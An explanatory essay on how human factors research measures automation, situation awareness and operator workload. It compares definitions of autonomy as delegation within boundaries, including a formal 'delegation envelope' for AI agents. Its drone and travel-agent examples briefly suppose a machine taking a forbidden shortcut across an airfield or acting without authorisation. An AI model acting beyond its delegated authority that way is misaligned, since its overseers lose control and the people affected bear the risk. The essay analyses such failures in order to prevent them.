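# Autonomy as delegation within boundaries, and why supervising imperfect automation is hard work

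## What do automation, workload and situation awareness mean, and how are they measured?

Automation is a machine doing a task that a person would otherwise do. The person usually still has a job, such as flying the aircraft, directing traffic or monitoring a plant. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have spent decades examining how automation affects that person. They describe how much of the work the machine has taken over, check whether the person still knows what is going on (situation awareness), and measure how hard the person is working (workload).

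A widely used definition of automation, from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), is a machine executing a function that a human previously carried out. Taylor's *What to Automate* (2013) adopts this definition, and the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, uses nearly the same wording. Read literally, the definition covers only jobs that people once did. It might exclude stopping a cyber-attack in milliseconds, because people have only defended networks more slowly, so "would otherwise do" is the safer phrase.

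### A pilot and an autopilot

During cruise, an airliner's autopilot moves the controls to follow the route and altitude the pilot has entered. The pilot watches the instruments, changes the settings when air traffic control gives a new instruction, and takes over if the autopilot goes wrong or switches off. The pilot is the operator, meaning the person who uses the machine, watches it or has to take over from it. Researchers call this supervisory control, which means setting goals for a machine, watching it carry them out and intervening when necessary.

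The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs in which operators have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". A pilot on a quiet night flight over the ocean is a good example. The pilot mostly needs vigilance, meaning sustained attention to rare and unpredictable signals, and this attention can start to slip within half an hour.

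Suppose the flight computer works out a detour around a storm. If the aircraft holds its course until the pilot presses a button to accept the detour, the pilot is in the loop, meaning that a person approves each action. If the aircraft turns on its own and the pilot watches and can cancel the turn, the pilot is on the loop. *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a study by the U.S. Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist of how airmen and autonomous systems could work together, treats on-the-loop control as another name for supervisory control.

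Beyond it the office places full autonomy, where a person can neither guide the machine nor step in. Its example is a system on the F-16 fighter that watches for an impending crash into the ground, takes control at the last possible instant, flies the recovery and then gives the pilot back an aircraft with level wings. (A Defense Science Board study of 2016 uses "autonomy" differently, for what results when someone delegates a decision to an authorised entity that may act within specific boundaries.)

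The same pilot can therefore be in the loop for the route, on the loop for the altitude and outside it for ground avoidance on one flight. A useful description of an aircraft's automation has to treat each function separately.

### How much the machine does

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were writing about undersea vehicles that a person operates from a distance. What most later researchers took from them was a scale of ten levels, running from a computer that gives no help to a computer that ignores the person. In its commonly used later form it goes roughly like this:

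| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
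| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Selects and acts alone, ignoring the person |

In-the-loop oversight ends at level 5, where the system acts only if the pilot approves. On-the-loop oversight begins at level 6, where the system acts unless the pilot objects. From level 8 upwards, a pilot who doesn't think to ask may never learn that there was an action to stop.

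The scale is mostly about choosing and acting, though. It has no obvious place for a weather display that sorts storms by severity and leaves the rest to the pilot. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by splitting a task into four stages at which a machine can help:

- gathering information (the radar scans the sky ahead)
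- analysing it (software works out which storms lie across the route)
- choosing an action (the computer recommends a detour to the north)
- carrying the action out (the autopilot flies the detour)

Each stage has its own level of automation. A cockpit can have highly automated analysis without automating any choices, and an autopilot can fly any route very precisely without helping decide where to go. Parasuraman and his co-authors argued that automation changes what people do rather than just removing some of it, so they wanted designers to have an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far.

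The degree of automation combines stage and level. It rises when a machine has more authority at a given stage or when its help extends to later stages. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) compared two degrees of automation, using 204 students who worked as simulated air traffic controllers. The students had to spot pairs of aircraft that were going to pass too close and move one of them out of the way. For half of the students, the lower-degree automation highlighted every pair at the same height on converging paths. Some of those pairs would have passed safely, so the student still had to judge each one and act. For the other half, the higher-degree automation picked out the real conflicts and itself sent one aircraft up 1,000 feet. Both versions missed the same six conflicts out of 30.

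There is little doubt which of those two has the higher degree of automation, because one does everything the other does and more. Many real systems are harder to rank. For example, it is unclear whether a machine that analyses very well but never acts is more or less automated than one that acts on crude rules. Degree of automation is better treated as a rough ordering than as a quantity.

Some researchers doubt that the levels are useful. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (Alonso and de la Puente, 2018) recounts how the engineer David Kaber reopened the question. Christopher Miller replied that levels are only an attempt to reduce a relationship with many dimensions to fewer, while Mica Endsley defended their benefits. Jamieson and Skraaning, in their response to Kaber, agreed that models built on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex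 systems. They wanted research to focus less on artificial laboratory tasks and more on the problems that designers of real plants face. That seems a fair objection to using the models to predict behaviour, but the stages and levels are still useful for describing the automation that two experimental groups were given.

### Whether the person knows what is going on

Endsley, who was the Air Force's chief scientist when *Autonomous Horizons* came out, also developed the standard account of situation awareness, which has three levels. Level 1 is perceiving what is happening, as when a pilot sees that the altitude reading is falling. Level 2 is understanding what that means in light of the pilot's goals. In this example, the pilot realizes that the autopilot is in a descent mode they didn't intend to select. Level 3 is projecting what comes next, such as that the aircraft might hit a ridge in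 two minutes.

The levels build on each other, so a failure at one level undermines the levels above it. A pilot who never saw a reading can't work out what it meant. According to Alonso and de la Puente, many problems of situation awareness start at the lowest level, with information that the display didn't clearly provide. A pilot can also fail only at the highest level, for example by reading every instrument correctly and knowing which mode the autopilot is in, but not knowing what it will do when the aircraft reaches the next point on the route.

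Researchers can't simply ask people how aware they are, since people don't know what they have missed. The best-known alternative is to freeze a simulation. While the operator is flying or directing traffic, the simulator stops without warning and the displays go blank. The operator then answers questions at all three levels of situation awareness, such as what their altitude is, which mode the autopilot is in, and which aircraft will come closest to them in the next few minutes. The researchers compare the answers with the simulator's record of that moment, and then the task resumes. Endsley's version is called the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT).

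The method's advantage is that a pilot who is confident but wrong about the situation gets a low score. But freezing the simulation interrupts the task, people may begin to memorise whatever they expect questions about, and the method needs a simulator. It also depends on memory, so a pilot who doesn't remember a number but knows exactly where to look for it will do worse on the test than in the air.

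Pausing a simulation doesn't by itself test situation awareness. Griffiths and colleagues paused their air traffic task every three minutes, but they left the aircraft on the screen and had the students rate their own workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. Those ratings couldn't show whether a student had noticed a conflict.

Good performance also doesn't show that awareness is intact. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* measured all three separately as thirty people worked through simulation trials at various levels of automation. When the machine took over selecting among options, workload was lower and situation awareness was higher, but performance improved only slightly, so performance alone would have revealed almost nothing about the other two changes. The result also fits poorly with the summary in *Autonomous Horizons*, where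 the U.S. Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist says people keep their awareness more easily when automation gathers information or carries out actions than when it generates or selects options. A study of thirty people on one task can't settle the question, but it is a reason not to assume that a given stage of automation always has the same effect on awareness.

### How hard the person is working

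Workload is the demand a task makes on a person relative to that person's capacity. The same crosswind landing may be hard work for a trainee and light work for a captain with twenty years' experience, but harder for that captain at the end of a long night.

Researchers usually can't infer workload from performance. Vogl, Hayes and colleagues (2020) explain why in *A Case for a Measurement of Incremental Workload*, a review for the US Army's aeromedical laboratory. As a task gets harder, people try harder, so for a while their effort rises and their results stay the same. Performance starts to drop when demand exceeds what they can supply, a point researchers call the redline. A pilot just short of the redline may fly a course no worse than a pilot who is making little effort. Errors don't prove overload either, because in some tasks, such as reading a blurred letter on an eye chart, extra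 effort doesn't improve the result.

So researchers usually ask. The questionnaire they reach for most often is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. It has six scales:

- mental demand: how much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task took
- physical demand: how much pushing, pulling, turning and so on
- temporal demand: how much time pressure the person felt
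- performance: how successful the person thinks they were
- effort: how hard they had to work to do that well
- frustration: how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they felt

After the task, the operator rates each scale by marking a line with 21 ticks, which researchers commonly score from 0 to 100 in steps of five. Five of the lines run from low to high, but the performance line runs from good to poor, so a high score there means the operator thinks they did badly.

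To weight the six scales, the operator compares them in all 15 possible pairs (6 × 5 ÷ 2) and picks the scale in each pair that contributed more to the workload of that task. A scale's weight is the number of times the operator picked it, from 0 to 5, so the six weights always add up to 15. The final score is the weighted mean of the ratings, calculated by multiplying each rating by its weight, adding up the products and dividing by 15.

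The table covers two invented jobs. In one, a pilot watches an autopilot that keeps dropping out of the mode the pilot has set. In the other, an air traffic controller handles busy airspace without automation. Each cell gives the rating, the weight and their product.

| Scale | Watching the faulty autopilot | Directing traffic by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 × 5 = 400 | 80 × 5 = 400 |
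| Physical demand | 10 × 0 = 0 | 10 × 0 = 0 |
| Temporal demand | 40 × 2 = 80 | 80 × 3 = 240 |
| Performance | 40 × 1 = 40 | 35 × 2 = 70 |
| Effort | 70 × 3 = 210 | 75 × 4 = 300 |
| Frustration | 75 × 4 = 300 | 20 × 1 = 20 |
| Sum of products | 1,030 | 1,030 |
| Score (sum ÷ 15) | 68.7 | 68.7 |

The controller and the pilot have the same overall score, but their jobs are very different. The controller is rushed but fairly content, while the pilot has time to spare but rates frustration at 75, against the controller's 20. The jobs are equally demanding in a sense, but the overall scores don't show that they need different remedies. Slower traffic would help the controller but do very little for the pilot, who needs an autopilot that stays in its mode.

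Many researchers skip the 15 comparisons and take the plain average of the six ratings, which Vogl and colleagues describe as simpler. This can change the score considerably. The pilot's score falls from 68.7 to 52.5 (315 ÷ 6), because the physical demand of sitting in a seat now counts as much as the frustration. It is therefore worth checking how each team calculated its scores before comparing two experiments. Even when the methods match, the score is most useful for comparing one condition with another, because it isn't a percentage and there is no agreed threshold above which work becomes too much.

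The low end of the frustration scale covers feeling complacent as well as secure, content and relaxed. An operator may therefore report no frustration because the machine works very well or because they have stopped checking it.

### Checking the ratings against something else

All of this depends on people reporting their own state, and Vogl and colleagues describe the problems with that. Operators usually fill in the questionnaire after the task, so their answers depend on memory. Things outside the task can also affect the answers, and nobody can correct a pilot who reports that a flight was exhausting. Asking during the task avoids the memory problem. In one method, developed for air traffic controllers, a light flashes every two minutes and the controller rates the workload from 1 to 5 on a small keypad. This is quick, but it still distracts the controller from the traffic for a moment.

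Researchers can measure workload without asking the pilot to rate it by adding a second task. The pilot flies while answering radio calls or doing sums, with instructions to always put the flying first. As the flying gets harder, the pilot has less capacity left over, and the answers to the sums get slower and worse. This decline shows how much spare capacity the pilot had. To interpret it, the researchers need to know how well the pilot does each task alone, and they need a second task that doesn't compete for the same eyes and hands. They also need to choose the setting carefully, because an extra task that disturbs the main one is dangerous on a real road, though only a nuisance in a simulator.

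Workload can also be measured from the body. Under higher workload the heart tends to beat faster, the pupils widen, and electrodes on the scalp pick up more activity in the slow theta band and less in the alpha band. Researchers can record these signals without asking questions or adding a second task. But fitness, fear and fatigue also affect them, and pupils react to light, which is a serious problem in a cockpit when the aircraft flies in and out of cloud.

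Every method has its own weakness, so the usual advice is to combine them. Griffiths and colleagues combined two by having their students give quick ratings during the task and complete the NASA-TLX after each half-hour scenario, but both are self-reports and could be wrong in the same direction. Combining different kinds of measure is a stronger check, but their results often conflict. Performance, physiology and ratings can each rise, fall or stay the same, which makes 27 combinations, and all three move in the same direction in only two of them. Vogl and colleagues give a case that is hard to interpret, in which performance holds steady, physiological activity falls and the person reports a heavier load.

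Supervisors of automation are especially likely to produce readings like that. While the autopilot flies well, the pilot does little that anyone could score, and a pilot sitting still may look calm on a heart monitor. Much of the evidence about how demanding the monitoring is therefore comes from the pilot's own account, despite its faults.

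## What does it mean to call autonomy delegation within boundaries?

The Defense Science Board is a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice. In November 2014 a senior Pentagon official asked it what stood in the way of wider use of autonomy in the armed forces, and a group led by Ruth David and Paul Nielsen published its answer in June 2016. People were already using "autonomy" in many senses, so the group began by defining it as the result of the "delegation of a decision to an authorized entity to take action within specific boundaries" (Defense Science Board, 2016).

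On this definition, a machine's autonomy depends on what people delegate to it as well as on how it works. Two identical drones can differ in autonomy if one operator lets the drone choose its route and the other draws the route by hand.

### The parts of the definition

Suppose a survey company is mapping a flooded valley with a drone. Its flight manager draws an area on a map, sets a maximum height and a minimum battery reserve, and leaves the drone to work out a route.

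The manager delegates a decision, in this case the choice of route. A drone that followed a line the manager had drawn would save some work, but it wouldn't decide anything. Each decision also has to be considered separately, because the manager might delegate the route and still choose which villages to photograph first.

The Board's wording doesn't mention who delegates, but somebody has to, and that person must be entitled to make the decision. A manager without permission to fly over the nearby airfield can't pass that permission on to a drone. The manager also keeps the right to change the limits or call the drone back, which makes delegating a decision different from giving it away.

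The recipient is an "authorized entity", which can be a person or a machine. A junior surveyor whom the manager sent out by boat with the same map and instructions would qualify. A thief who stole the drone and flew the same route would not be authorized, however good the photographs were.

The boundaries may concern place (stay over the valley), time (land before dusk), kind of action (take photographs but don't drop anything) or risk (turn back if the wind passes a certain speed). A boundary may also be very tight, such as a corridor ten metres wide that leaves a drone hardly any choice of route.

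### Authority and capability

In addition to delegation, the Board requires an autonomous system to be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action" to reach a goal, based on its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. It classes a system as merely automated if prescriptive rules govern it and permit no deviation. Without this further requirement, many simple machines would count as autonomous. For example, a homeowner who sets a thermostat to 19 degrees has delegated the decision about when to run the boiler and has set the limits on that decision.

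For the survey drone, knowledge of the world might be a map showing the power lines, knowledge of itself might be its remaining battery charge, and knowledge of the situation might be that rain is approaching. Composing a course of action means planning a route that nobody stored in advance. A drone that has two stored routes and takes the sheltered one on windy days selects but doesn't compose, so it falls just short of the definition.

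The Board doesn't say how much composing a system must do to count as autonomous. Its distinction also depends on what "rules" means, since even a route planner never deviates from its own code. The distinction is usable if "rules" means only rules about the task, such as flying a particular line, and not the instructions that all software executes. Even then, two engineers could reasonably disagree about whether a particular autopilot qualifies.

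The definition therefore contains two tests, and a system can pass either one without passing the other. A system passes the authority test if someone entitled to make a decision has delegated it to that system and the action falls inside the limits. It passes the capability test if it can compose and select its own courses of action.

The thermostat has authority without capability. Its owner has put it in charge of the boiler, but it can only compare the temperature with a setting and open or close a switch. The drone that picks its own route around the valley has both authority and capability, as long as it stays inside the area the manager drew.

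Suppose the drone's planner calculates that cutting across the airfield would be faster, and the drone takes that route. Its capability hasn't changed, but it no longer has authority. On a strict reading of the Board's sentence, it has stopped being autonomous because it is acting outside its boundaries, though most people would say it has become more autonomous than its manager wanted. The Board doesn't discuss this case. It is probably clearest to say that the drone is using an autonomous capability without authority. This suggests that the drone needs something to stop it at the edge of its area, rather than a better route planner, which would only find more shortcuts.

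The Board explicitly counts planning and expert advisory systems as autonomous, although a planner that may only advise is the hardest case for the definition. For example, software might design excellent survey routes that a drone will not fly until a person approves them. This software easily passes the capability test, but it seems to fail the definition because it has no authority to act. The Board calls planning and advisory systems "autonomy at rest" because they operate in software, and contrasts them with "autonomy in motion", which covers robots and vehicles. One of its commercial examples is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments to cancer doctors within 30 seconds.

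One could reconcile this with the definition by saying that the software has authority over the smaller decision of which options to put forward. That decision can matter a lot, because a doctor who sees three treatments out of ten chooses only among those three. But then "take action" has to include producing a list, which stretches the phrase's usual meaning. The Board seems to have considered only capability when it drew up this category.

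### Who sets the boundaries, and who can move them

In the Board's account, people set most of the limits before a system exists. They define the envelope of possible behaviour and the range of rules of engagement, which are a military's rules about when and how it may use force. During development, people set the limits for a range of missions and train the system, while the machine learns how to behave in standard and unplanned situations. Once in use, the machine might keep learning within its bounds, or its commanders might restrict it to what it has already learned. People set the parameters of each mission, and the Board would let only people change those parameters or the rules of engagement.

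Several people therefore set limits for the same machine. In the valley, the manufacturer's software might keep the drone below 120 metres, the aviation authority below 100 and the manager below 90. The drone may do only what all of them allow, so it has to stay below 90 metres. The person watching the flight may have set none of these limits and may not know the reasons for them. If the drone requests a climb to 110 metres to clear a pylon, that person needs to know whose limits the climb would break.

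The Board also warns that operational boundaries depend on the situation, can change over time and may violate the assumptions behind the design. It wants operators to understand how competent the machine is and when it may be working outside its limits. The direct way to do this is to encode the limits in the machine. A more thorough way is to run a simulation alongside the machine to work out how the machine should behave inside and outside those limits. For machines that learn, the Board suggests giving human colleagues a record of the machine's training, much as soldiers can judge a new colleague by service history and rank.

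The Board says that in some sense no behaviour is completely autonomous, because every act of war has to follow policy. It also says that no machine or person is truly autonomous in the strict sense, so it sometimes speaks of autonomous capabilities instead of autonomous systems. This fits its definition. If autonomy comes from delegation within limits, a machine without any limits wouldn't be at the top of the scale, because nobody would have delegated anything to it.

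A diagram in the study compares two kinds of oversight. A person in the loop confirms actions within the limits and refuses those outside the design constraints or the operational context. A person on the loop steps in only as needed, and may allow actions outside either boundary to take advantage of new opportunities.

In the Board's diagram, the supervisor on the loop has an unusual role, because they can extend the machine's permission as well as stop it. A pilot watching an autopilot is there mainly to stop actions such as a turn. If the drone's camera shows people on a roof just beyond the edge of the survey area, the supervisor can let it cross the boundary to look. That could be very valuable, but it is a harder judgement than a veto, since the drone would be working where nobody had planned for it to go. The supervisor also needs the authority to make the exception, and can waive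 a boundary set by the manager but not one set by the aviation authority.

### Rival definitions

The Defense Science Board had used a looser definition four years earlier. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) counts any capability that someone delegates to a machine as autonomous. The Board's task force noted that engineers first used the term for the fly-ball governor, a device with spinning weights that regulated steam engines. Governors and thermostats are therefore autonomous under the 2012 definition but only automated under the 2016 one.

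The 2012 task force saw little value in definitions of autonomy. It had watched the armed services spend time and money reconciling competing ones, and it feared that the effort was feeding worries about machines acting without limits. It preferred to treat autonomy as a capability of people and machines together, and it stressed that people supervise every autonomous system at some level. Its complaint about the time spent on definitions is fair, but a definition that treats a steam governor and a replanning drone alike isn't much help to somebody supervising the drone, because the drone can do things its supervisor hasn't thought of.

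Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, took the 2012 report as their starting point and argued that "autonomy" runs two ideas together. One is self-sufficiency, the ability to take care of oneself, as when French speakers call a person who can live independently *autonome*. The other is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region of a country. Bradshaw and his co-authors plot them against each other, which gives four combinations:

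| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust: the machine has more freedom than it can handle | The machine works well but people may not understand it |
| **Low self-directedness** | Burden: people have to do most of the work | Under-reliance: people hold back a capable machine |

Their example of under-reliance is NASA's early Mars rovers. The rovers could do more on their own than NASA allowed, but a failure would have been very expensive, so a sizeable team of engineers directed them in detail. Whether that was a mistake depends on how likely failure was, and caution about a machine that nobody can repair doesn't seem unreasonable.

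Self-sufficiency and self-directedness resemble capability and authority, but they aren't the same. The drone over the airfield is highly self-directed, though nobody gave it the authority to be there. Self-sufficiency doesn't require a machine to compose plans. Bradshaw and colleagues say that even a thermostat has an admirable amount of both qualities for its one narrow task, at least until it goes out of calibration. The same thermostat would be hopeless as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica, which is why they insist that self-sufficiency is always relative to a situation. They say the same of people, since a Navy SEAL seems highly autonomous but depends on a team, which depends on the wider mission. The Board cited their article in 2016 when it said that no machine and no person is truly autonomous.

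The U.S. Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist described autonomy differently in 2015, saying that people can think of it as "well-designed and highly capable automation". Autonomous systems have more sensors and more complex software, work across a wider range of conditions and can respond to situations that their designers didn't anticipate. On this view, autonomy differs from automation in degree, whereas the 2016 study separated the two. The description also omits authority. A drone that crosses into forbidden airspace is as well designed and capable as it was before, so it still counts as autonomous by this standard.

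However, the same office uses "full autonomy" in a different sense for the F-16's ground-avoidance system. That system counts as fully autonomous because nobody can interrupt it, even though it does only one job, in one kind of emergency that its designers anticipated very precisely. Judged by the 2016 tests, it has authority within tight limits. It may also pass the capability test in a small way, because it projects possible escape paths before it acts.

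A newer group of researchers studies human-autonomy teaming, in which a person and a machine have distinct roles and work towards a shared goal. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) reviews this work and compares two machines a fighter pilot might rely on. The pilot sets a heading on an autopilot much as a passenger picks a floor in a lift, but would probably recoil at flying a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted wingman. The pilot's life depends on the decisions of both machines. The pilot can easily predict and check the autopilot, but may wonder whether the drone will help when needed and whether it understands the threats in the same way.

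Lyons and colleagues argue that, since machines are deterministic and run on algorithms, the distinction between automation and autonomy lies "in the eye of the human beholder". The survey drone could then be automation to the engineer who wrote its planner and autonomy to the manager who can't tell where it will turn next. This usefully describes how people treat machines, but it is a poor rule for classifying them because the answer depends on who is looking.

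Their review also refers to authority, but locates it differently from the Board. Automation may have a lot of freedom in how it carries out a task, but it has no authority to decide the contexts and conditions in which it operates. An autonomous system has some authority to direct its own actions and may cope with situations outside its design. On a strict reading, the survey drone could be mere automation, however well it plans, because the manager has fixed where and when it works. Elsewhere the review adopts a definition centred on teamwork, under which an autonomous machine does both the task work and the teamwork of a human colleague. An advisory planner that discussed its routes with the manager might meet that standard, but a drone that flew excellent routes without communicating might not.

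The definition with the most practical consequences applies only to weapons. The 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09 defines a weapon system as autonomous if it, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). This includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The 2012 version used the phrase "human operator". According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the Pentagon dropped "human" but defined an operator as a person, so the change appears to make little difference.

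The directive's definition doesn't depend on whether the weapon can compose a plan. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes it as arguably autonomous in the Pentagon's technical sense. But if the Harpy simply attacks whatever gives off the right kind of signal, it would be automated under the 2016 study's definition. Conversely, an unarmed aircraft that plans an entire reconnaissance mission passes both of the Board's tests, but it wouldn't be an autonomous weapon under the directive because it engages no targets.

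"Can" could refer to what the weapon is able to do or to what its users permit. Just Security discusses the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which could plausibly count as autonomous based on their technical abilities. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, however, an operator still makes the final decision on each target. In practice, then, the drones run as semi-autonomous weapons, which may engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. Just Security reads the definition as requiring a weapon to be both able and authorised to act without the operator. This is close to the 2016 study's combination of authority and capability, although the quoted definition mentions only ability.

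The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve every attack, though people often assume it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS from before the 2023 revision, points out that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The 2023 revision kept a looser standard, which asks for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

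The wording may have changed since, as the White House ordered the Pentagon in 2026 to review and update the directive within 90 days. Other official guidance has already changed. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes revised targeting doctrine that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop. But a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

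Philosophers usually mean something more demanding than any of this. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law" or "governance", and in moral philosophy an autonomous person lives by their own principles or values. Nobody can delegate that kind of autonomy. The manager can let the drone choose its route, but the drone is still pursuing the manager's goal. Some computer scientists want a similar standard for machines. Bradshaw and his co-authors mention Michael Luck and colleagues, who argued that autonomy should mean generating one's own goals. A manager might prefer a machine that met only the Board's standard to one that met Luck's.

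The table shows how much the definitions differ when applied to the same four cases. Some entries are interpretations, because few of these writers had such cases in mind. The directive is not included because none of the four cases is a weapon.

| Definition | Thermostat | Drone inside its area | Drone outside its area | Planner that only advises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board, 2016 | No | Yes | Capable but not authorised | Yes, as autonomy at rest |
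| Defense Science Board, 2012 | Yes | Yes | No, nobody delegated this | Yes |
| Bradshaw and colleagues | Yes, for one narrow task | Yes, if it can cope there | Self-directed, perhaps not self-sufficient | Self-sufficient but not self-directed |
| U.S. Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist | No | Yes, if it copes with surprises | The same as inside | Partly, as a decision aid |
| Lyons and colleagues | No | Depends on the user's view | Depends on the user's view | Only if it works as a teammate |
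| Philosophical self-government | No | No | No | No |

The 2016 definition seems the most useful of these for someone supervising a machine, mainly because it distinguishes what the machine can do from what it is allowed to do, and a supervisor has to judge each separately.

### A formal version for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools and choosing its own actions. Its limits are rarely lines on a map. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose a formal way to write them down, which they call a delegation envelope. The envelope is the set of actions that an agent may take without asking, and an action belongs to it only if four conditions, or predicates, all hold:

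- semantic: the action fits what the person actually asked for
- evidentiary: it rests on information that the agent may use and that is recent enough
- procedural: the agent is carrying it out by a permitted method
- institutional: the agent has the authority to do it

In symbols, if A is the set of actions available to the agent, the envelope is D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}. The Greek letters stand for the four predicates in the order above, and ∧ means "and", so an action that fails any one of them is excluded. Inside the envelope, the agent may act alone. At the boundary, it must ask. Outside the envelope, it must either refer the matter to someone with more authority or do nothing.

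The main example is an agent that rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting has moved. The agent must identify the right traveller, find a flight that arrives before the meeting, use the current travel policy and seat information less than 15 minutes old, and follow the approved steps. It may act alone only if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than 200. An agent that met all these conditions could hold a fare and draft a message about the change, but it would need approval to buy a ticket outside those terms or to alter an international itinerary. An agent that relied on last year's travel policy would fail on evidence, even if it found the ideal flight.

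Most of this expands the authority test, but it also covers whether the machine is doing what the person intends, which a line on a map leaves out. The Board mentions airliner accidents in the 1990s in which the crew was trying to stay on the descent path to the runway while the flight computer was carrying out a go-around, a climb away from the runway for another attempt. Such a mismatch can be dangerous even if the computer stays within its permissions. The semantic predicate is meant to cover these mismatches, although in practice somebody still has to notice them.

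Capability isn't one of the four predicates. An agent may have full authority to rebook flights and still be bad at it, and Armesto and Kolb treat poor answers and unauthorised ones as separate kinds of failure. Giving a weak agent broad authority would be a case of what Bradshaw and his co-authors call over-trust.

Software often can't determine with certainty whether a predicate holds, for instance when it has to infer the traveller's wishes from a hurried email. Armesto and Kolb therefore give a second version, in which the probability that all four predicates hold must reach a threshold, and that threshold rises or stays the same as the action becomes more severe. In an invented example, an agent gives each predicate a 0.97 probability of holding, and the four are independent. The probability that all four hold is lower, at 0.97⁴ or about 0.89. If the threshold is 0.80 for holding a fare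 and 0.95 for buying a ticket, the agent may hold the fare but not buy the ticket.

The formalism also covers sequences of actions, because each step can be permissible by itself while the whole sequence is not. An employee may be allowed to draft payments and to approve them, but many institutions forbid the same person to do both for one payment. Similarly, each leg of the survey drone's route may be safe, although flying all of them would leave it without enough battery to get home. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a condition on the whole sequence, which can cover ordering, accumulated risk and the separation of duties.

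One weakness is that the definition alone doesn't identify which actions are "at the boundary", because every action is either in the set or outside it. In the travel example, the agent is supposed to ask about a fare increase close to the cap, but an increase of 195 is inside the envelope because the written rule allows 200 or less. To make the agent ask, somebody would have to specify a margin, such as any increase above 180.

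Armesto and Kolb also report no experiment testing the proposal, and both are executives at a company that develops related software. They suggest testing it by counting how often agents act without authority and how often they ask unnecessarily. Counting both is sensible, because an agent that asks about everything never oversteps its limits but leaves the person with most of the work.

### Vague limits, moving conditions and responsibility

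People often can't state a boundary precisely. The Pentagon lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, and gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as one example. Just Security points out that the Pentagon hasn't made clear how tightly bound such a group must be. "Any armoured vehicle" is presumably too broad, but many possible groups fall between that and one formation. Civilian limits can be imprecise too. A manager who tells a drone to keep away from crowds probably hasn't decided whether six people on a bridge are a crowd.

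The definition is still useful, as people delegate to each other in vague terms all the time. An employee who is unsure what the boss meant can ask, and so can a machine if its designers have made it recognise unclear cases. Vagueness is also partly measurable. Armesto and Kolb suggest rewording the instructions without changing their meaning and checking how much the envelope changes. Suppose the original wording allows ten actions and a reworded version also allows ten, but only eight appear in both. Together the two versions allow 12 actions and disagree about four, so the stability is 1 − 4/12, or about 0.67. A low score would be a good reason to rewrite the instructions before delegating anything, but a high score would show only that the machine interprets them consistently, and its interpretation could still be wrong.

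Even precise boundaries can fail when conditions change. The flood might bring down a power line in the middle of the survey area, leaving the drone within its limits but flying towards a cable. Or someone might transmit false GPS signals, and the drone could cross the boundary while its instruments show it inside. The Board also says that machines that learn will outgrow the checks engineers carried out on them at the start, so a drone's original limits may no longer suit it a few months later.

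The usual remedy is to tie the limits to conditions instead of places, for example by allowing the drone to fly only while two independent position readings agree. Permission can also expire after an hour unless somebody renews it. Both measures help with changes the designer foresaw. With other changes, a person has to notice that the limits no longer suit the situation, but that person may have delegated the task to avoid having to watch it.

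The definition is weakest on responsibility. If the drone stays within every limit and still hits a parked car, its authority to be there and its capability to plan a route don't determine who should pay for the damage. The manager drew the area, the manufacturer wrote the route planner, and a supervisor may have had two seconds to react. Armesto and Kolb accept that an authorised action can still be harmful, because the policy that authorises it may be bad.

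Bradshaw and his co-authors hold that only people can bear responsibility for consequences, and that only people decide how much authority a machine gets. By contrast, *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* calls for policies on shared accountability, to apportion blame when a person and a machine fail at a task together. People may well blame a machine, but they can't fine or discipline it, so assigning it a share of the blame could leave nobody to answer for some of the harm. It seems better to divide responsibility among the people who set the limits, built the system and supervised it, according to what each could have known and done.

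That division can be very difficult. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander approved an attack on a formation that no longer exists, and it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for the tanks one by one. If they do, and the attack breaks the laws of war, it is also unclear whether the commander would be responsible.

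## Why do people pay less attention when a machine does most of the work?

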